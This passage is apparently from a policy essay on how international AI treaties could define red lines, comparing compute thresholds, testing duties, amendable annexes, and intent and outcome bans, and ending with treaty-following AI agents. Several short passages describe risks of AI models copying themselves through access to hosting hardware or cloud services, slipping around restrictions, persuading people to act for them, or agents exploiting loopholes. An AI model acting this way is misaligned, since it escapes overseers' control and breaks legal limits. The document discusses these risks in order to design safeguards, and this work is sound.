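Under the definitions, a training run is any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a company cannot avoid the limit by calling its work fine-tuning. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, so the parties count the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

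Some proponents of limiting training computation would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They treat computation as "an available proxy" because a developer can estimate it in advance. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, avoiding disputes over what counted as a "large" test.

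The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is a guess, as both drafts acknowledge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other proposals with thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 250-fold range, though different rules apply above each. The choice of threshold is arbitrary in the way Segerie defended as tolerable, because everyone is counting the same thing.

The limit also covers a great deal besides dangerous models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a broad limit suits people who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, but a government that only wanted to stop models from helping with biological weapons would give up far more than it needed to. Both drafts let the authority exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

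### What the limit does not count

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement*, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one trained today with 3⁵ times as much, about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

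The pace may have increased. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a company uses more computation, so this figure does not show how fast a fixed limit would become outdated. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR comment attributing a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computation.

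A model can also use more computation after training, while it works on a problem. In AISI's hacking puzzles, models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The limit does not cover this computation because it does not change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them, and that the trend towards using more computation at this stage could weaken the agreement they propose.

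The limit on further training has another gap, because it applies to each run and the article does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total nine times the limit. The authority would hear about each run, since reporting starts at 10²² FLOP, but drafters should add a sentence requiring the parties to count the runs together.

The drafts respond to better algorithms by restricting the research that produces them. The version on the book's website covers any improvement in training methods that makes models more capable or more efficient. Scher and colleagues narrow this to methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. The narrower wording allows more harmless research, but "significantly" and "dramatically" are as vague as anything in the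 Global Call. The exact limit therefore depends on a vaguely defined research ban.

The other safeguard is easier to apply because inspectors can compare the training code with a list of approved techniques. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on that list. But a new technique stays unlawful in those runs until the authority approves it, even if it would make models safer.

Pretraining loss could replace computation as the proxy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure for AI developers. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which Anthropic and other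 companies teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so a treaty would need a common set of text that no developer had used for training.

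### A duty to test, report and protect

A treaty could instead require developers to test a model, report the results and apply stated safeguards before they release it. Failing to report would be a breach, whatever the model can do. Amodei's waiting period is a similar rule. Governments have some experience with such duties, and METR's *Notes* describe a guide for laboratory staff on the California, New York, Illinois and European Union rules for leading developers.

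A company could also comply with the European rules and still release a dangerous model. CeSIA's *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice requires companies to define what level of risk they consider unacceptable. The agenda expects them to choose inadequate levels unless outsiders intervene. The code also requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, but the agenda considers the state of the art bad.

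A treaty that requires testing but does not set the number of runs would leave a similar gap. A developer could report that its model failed a dangerous task five times and then start selling it, even though five failures are very weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

Drafters can prevent this by specifying the number of runs, the tools, the state of the safeguards and who does the testing. Two requirements discussed at The Future Society's London meeting, part of the Athens Roundtable conference series, are easy to define. There was strong agreement that the testers should be fully independent of the industry, and participants also wanted developers to record their claims about a model in tamper-proof form before deploying it.

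One option that has been discussed is a market in licensed certifiers. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and the certifiers would write the technical criteria and check models against them. This would have people with the right expertise write the definitions, but certifiers competing for developers' business might be tempted to write lenient criteria.

The IDAIS signatories want developers to go beyond testing and "convincingly demonstrate" that their models will not cross a red line, but somebody has to decide what is convincing. Without that decision, a procedural duty does not rule out any model. A developer could lawfully sell a model that did alarmingly well on every dangerous task, provided the developer filed the report and added the listed safeguards.

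### A short ban with an amendable annex

A treaty could state its ban in a sentence and put the figures and tests in an annex that an expert body can change without new ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules work somewhat like this, and states added the Novichok nerve agents to them in 2019. CeSIA's agenda recommends legally precise text with a way to update the technical definitions as the science changes. It cites the EU, where guidelines and a code of practice are easier to revise than the AI Act.

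Such a body may need to loosen limits as well as tighten them. The agenda notes that OpenAI was afraid to publish GPT-2 and concludes that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

The two draft treaties give the power to change thresholds to different people.

| | Draft on the book's website | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | At first, the United States and China |
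| Urgent change to a threshold | The director-general can make it for 30 days | Same |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | A majority of members voting | Both governments must agree |
| Amending the main text | Every party must accept | The council must agree unanimously |

Governments would have good reasons to resist either arrangement. In the website's version, ten members make a quorum, so six states could keep a limit in force even if the United States and China objected. That limit might outlaw a model on which an American company had spent billions. In Scher and colleagues' version, neither the United States nor China can be outvoted, but every other country has to accept limits it can't vote on.

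A veto also lets either government weaken the limit over time by blocking every reduction. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year.

States might accept a narrower delegation, such as one where the treaty fixes what the parties measure and the experts can change only the figure, by at most a factor of three a year and with six months' notice. Legislatures would then know roughly what they were ratifying. But an annex can also hide a failure to agree. If states sign a ban on "substantial uplift, as defined in the annex" while the annex is still empty, they have agreed only on who will decide where the red line is.

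### Bans on outcomes and on intent

An outcome ban could prohibit companies from supplying an AI system that somebody then uses to kill a thousand people with a biological weapon. This rule is about as clear as a prohibition can be, but it is broken only after the people have died. It might make companies more careful, and it gives survivors grounds for compensation. However, a court would probably still have to decide whether the attacker would have succeeded without the AI, which is the same question of uplift that capability thresholds raise.

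A ban on intent can apply before anyone is hurt. Prosecutors might prove intent from messages, plans or the choice of training data. The protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, defines the banned weapons by what they are designed to do. They consider this approach too weak for superintelligence because it would not stop anyone from creating it by accident.

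Under both drafts, the parties don't have to prove that a developer aimed to create superintelligence. If someone trains an AI without authorisation and exceeds the limits, the parties "assume" that aim, so they only have to count operations. This is fair only if the conduct is good evidence of the aim. The same assumption would apply to a company that used too much computation on a translation model, and the definition gives the company no chance to prove that it had a different aim.

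### One prohibition in five wordings

The Global Call's red line on weapons of mass destruction could use any of these approaches. The illustrative wordings below cover only chemical and biological weapons.

- Computation: nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Procedure: nobody may release a model until independent testers have measured its uplift and the developer has applied the listed protections.
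- Annex: nobody may build or release a model that provides substantial uplift, as the annex defines it.
- Intent: nobody may build or supply a model for the purpose of making these weapons.
- Outcome: nobody may supply a model that someone then uses to make them.

In one hypothetical case, a cult retrains a small drug-discovery model to design poisons and does not release it. In a second, a weather service trains a very large forecasting model. In a third, a company releases a chatbot trained with slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The chatbot doubles a beginner's chance of making a weapon, but the trial before release was too small to detect this.

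| Wording | Cult's poison model | Weather model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Missed | Banned, unless the authority exempts it | Missed |
| Procedure | Missed, since the cult never releases it | Allowed after testing | Missed, unless the treaty sets the size of the trial |
| Annex | Caught, if the annex covers specialised models | Allowed | Caught, but only once a better trial reveals the uplift |
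| Intent | Caught | Allowed | Missed |
| Outcome | Missed, since the cult supplies it to nobody | Allowed | Caught after the weapon exists |

The limit on computation gets all three cases wrong. It was meant to stop general progress, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about one kind of harm. The ban on intent covers the cult without needing any numbers, but does nothing about a company with innocent purposes.

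The annex is the only wording that prohibits the chatbot itself before someone makes a weapon, and it must specify everything that "substantial uplift" leaves out, including the baseline, the users and the task. Drafters could narrow the annex's role by combining it with the duty of procedure. The annex would then set the size and design of the trial, and the result would determine which protections the developer had to add. Together with the ban on intent, this would cover the cult and the chatbot, and would require nothing more of the weather service once it had tested its model.

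### What the Athens Roundtable and CeSIA recommend

The Future Society cautions that the recommendations from London do not represent a full consensus. Participants broadly preferred gradual harmonisation to waiting for an ambitious treaty. They suggested model laws that each jurisdiction could adapt, perhaps drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law. The OECD could supply a shared vocabulary, and standards bodies could turn red lines into technical requirements. Model laws would let courts try out the wording before it went into a treaty. But each legislature might change the definitions slightly, and treaty negotiators would then have to reconcile them.

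Some of the red lines they discussed replace limits on what a model is able to do with limits on what it is allowed to do. These rules would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services, which would make it harder for a model to copy itself. They would also ban models from updating their own weights in real time, which is easier to define than "significantly improving themselves".

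These are conduct rules, because investigators can check what access a company gave a model. But they would forbid much ordinary software. A coding agent may need to manage cloud servers for its user, and a spam filter may update its weights whenever someone reports a message. Drafters would have to define "advanced" to exclude such cases, which could bring back a capability threshold. Participants also recognised that a capable model might find a way around the restrictions or persuade a person to act for it.

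CeSIA's agenda would begin with the companies' own thresholds. It complains that these are often so vague that a company can reinterpret them when its next model arrives. It proposes merging them, so that campaigners can say that all the major laboratories already support a minimum red line. It suggests starting with self-improvement, and quotes two thresholds from 2025:

- OpenAI's threshold included a generational improvement in its models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
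- Anthropic's was a year in which effective training computation, a measure that also counts better algorithms, grew as much as in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

Both thresholds measure the pace of progress, which is an improvement on "significantly". But OpenAI's corresponds to about five times the pace of 2024, and Anthropic's to twice the average pace of the preceding years. The two companies also measure progress differently, since OpenAI counts generations of models and defines a generation only by example. If the merged red line covers only what both companies already treat as unacceptable, it will probably be close to the looser threshold. Negotiators who want a stricter one would have to persuade at least one company to go beyond what it has promised.

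### AI agents that follow a treaty's text

Ambiguity would be a bigger problem if AI agents had to apply the treaty themselves. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. Governments could then reassure one another about their agents with less intrusive monitoring. The proposal responds partly to the risk of agents that obey a government but disregard its legal commitments, and that exploit loopholes without being told to. It acknowledges that developers struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints.

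Officials and lawyers can argue for years about an unclear treaty while each government follows its own interpretation. But a treaty-following agent has to choose an interpretation before it acts, and a government might run thousands of agents that all choose the same one. Suppose a treaty forbids "substantial" help with chemical weapons, and a civil defence agency asks its agents to model how a nerve agent would spread through a city. If the agents interpret the word broadly, the agency loses its planning tool, but if they interpret it narrowly, they might do the same calculation for an officer planning an attack.

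The proposal describes two ways to guide how agents interpret the treaty. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or states could write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal for the treaty. The tribunal could settle the meaning of "substantial", and every government could then update its agents. Until the tribunal ruled, two governments' agents could act on conflicting interpretations, and each government might accuse the other of cheating.

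Such agents could follow some of the substitutes for capability thresholds more easily than others. An agent told to start a training run can estimate the number of operations and refuse if it exceeds 10²⁴. It can also check whether someone has filed a test report. A ban based on intent would be much harder to follow, because the agent would have to judge whether the person giving the instruction was lying about its purpose.
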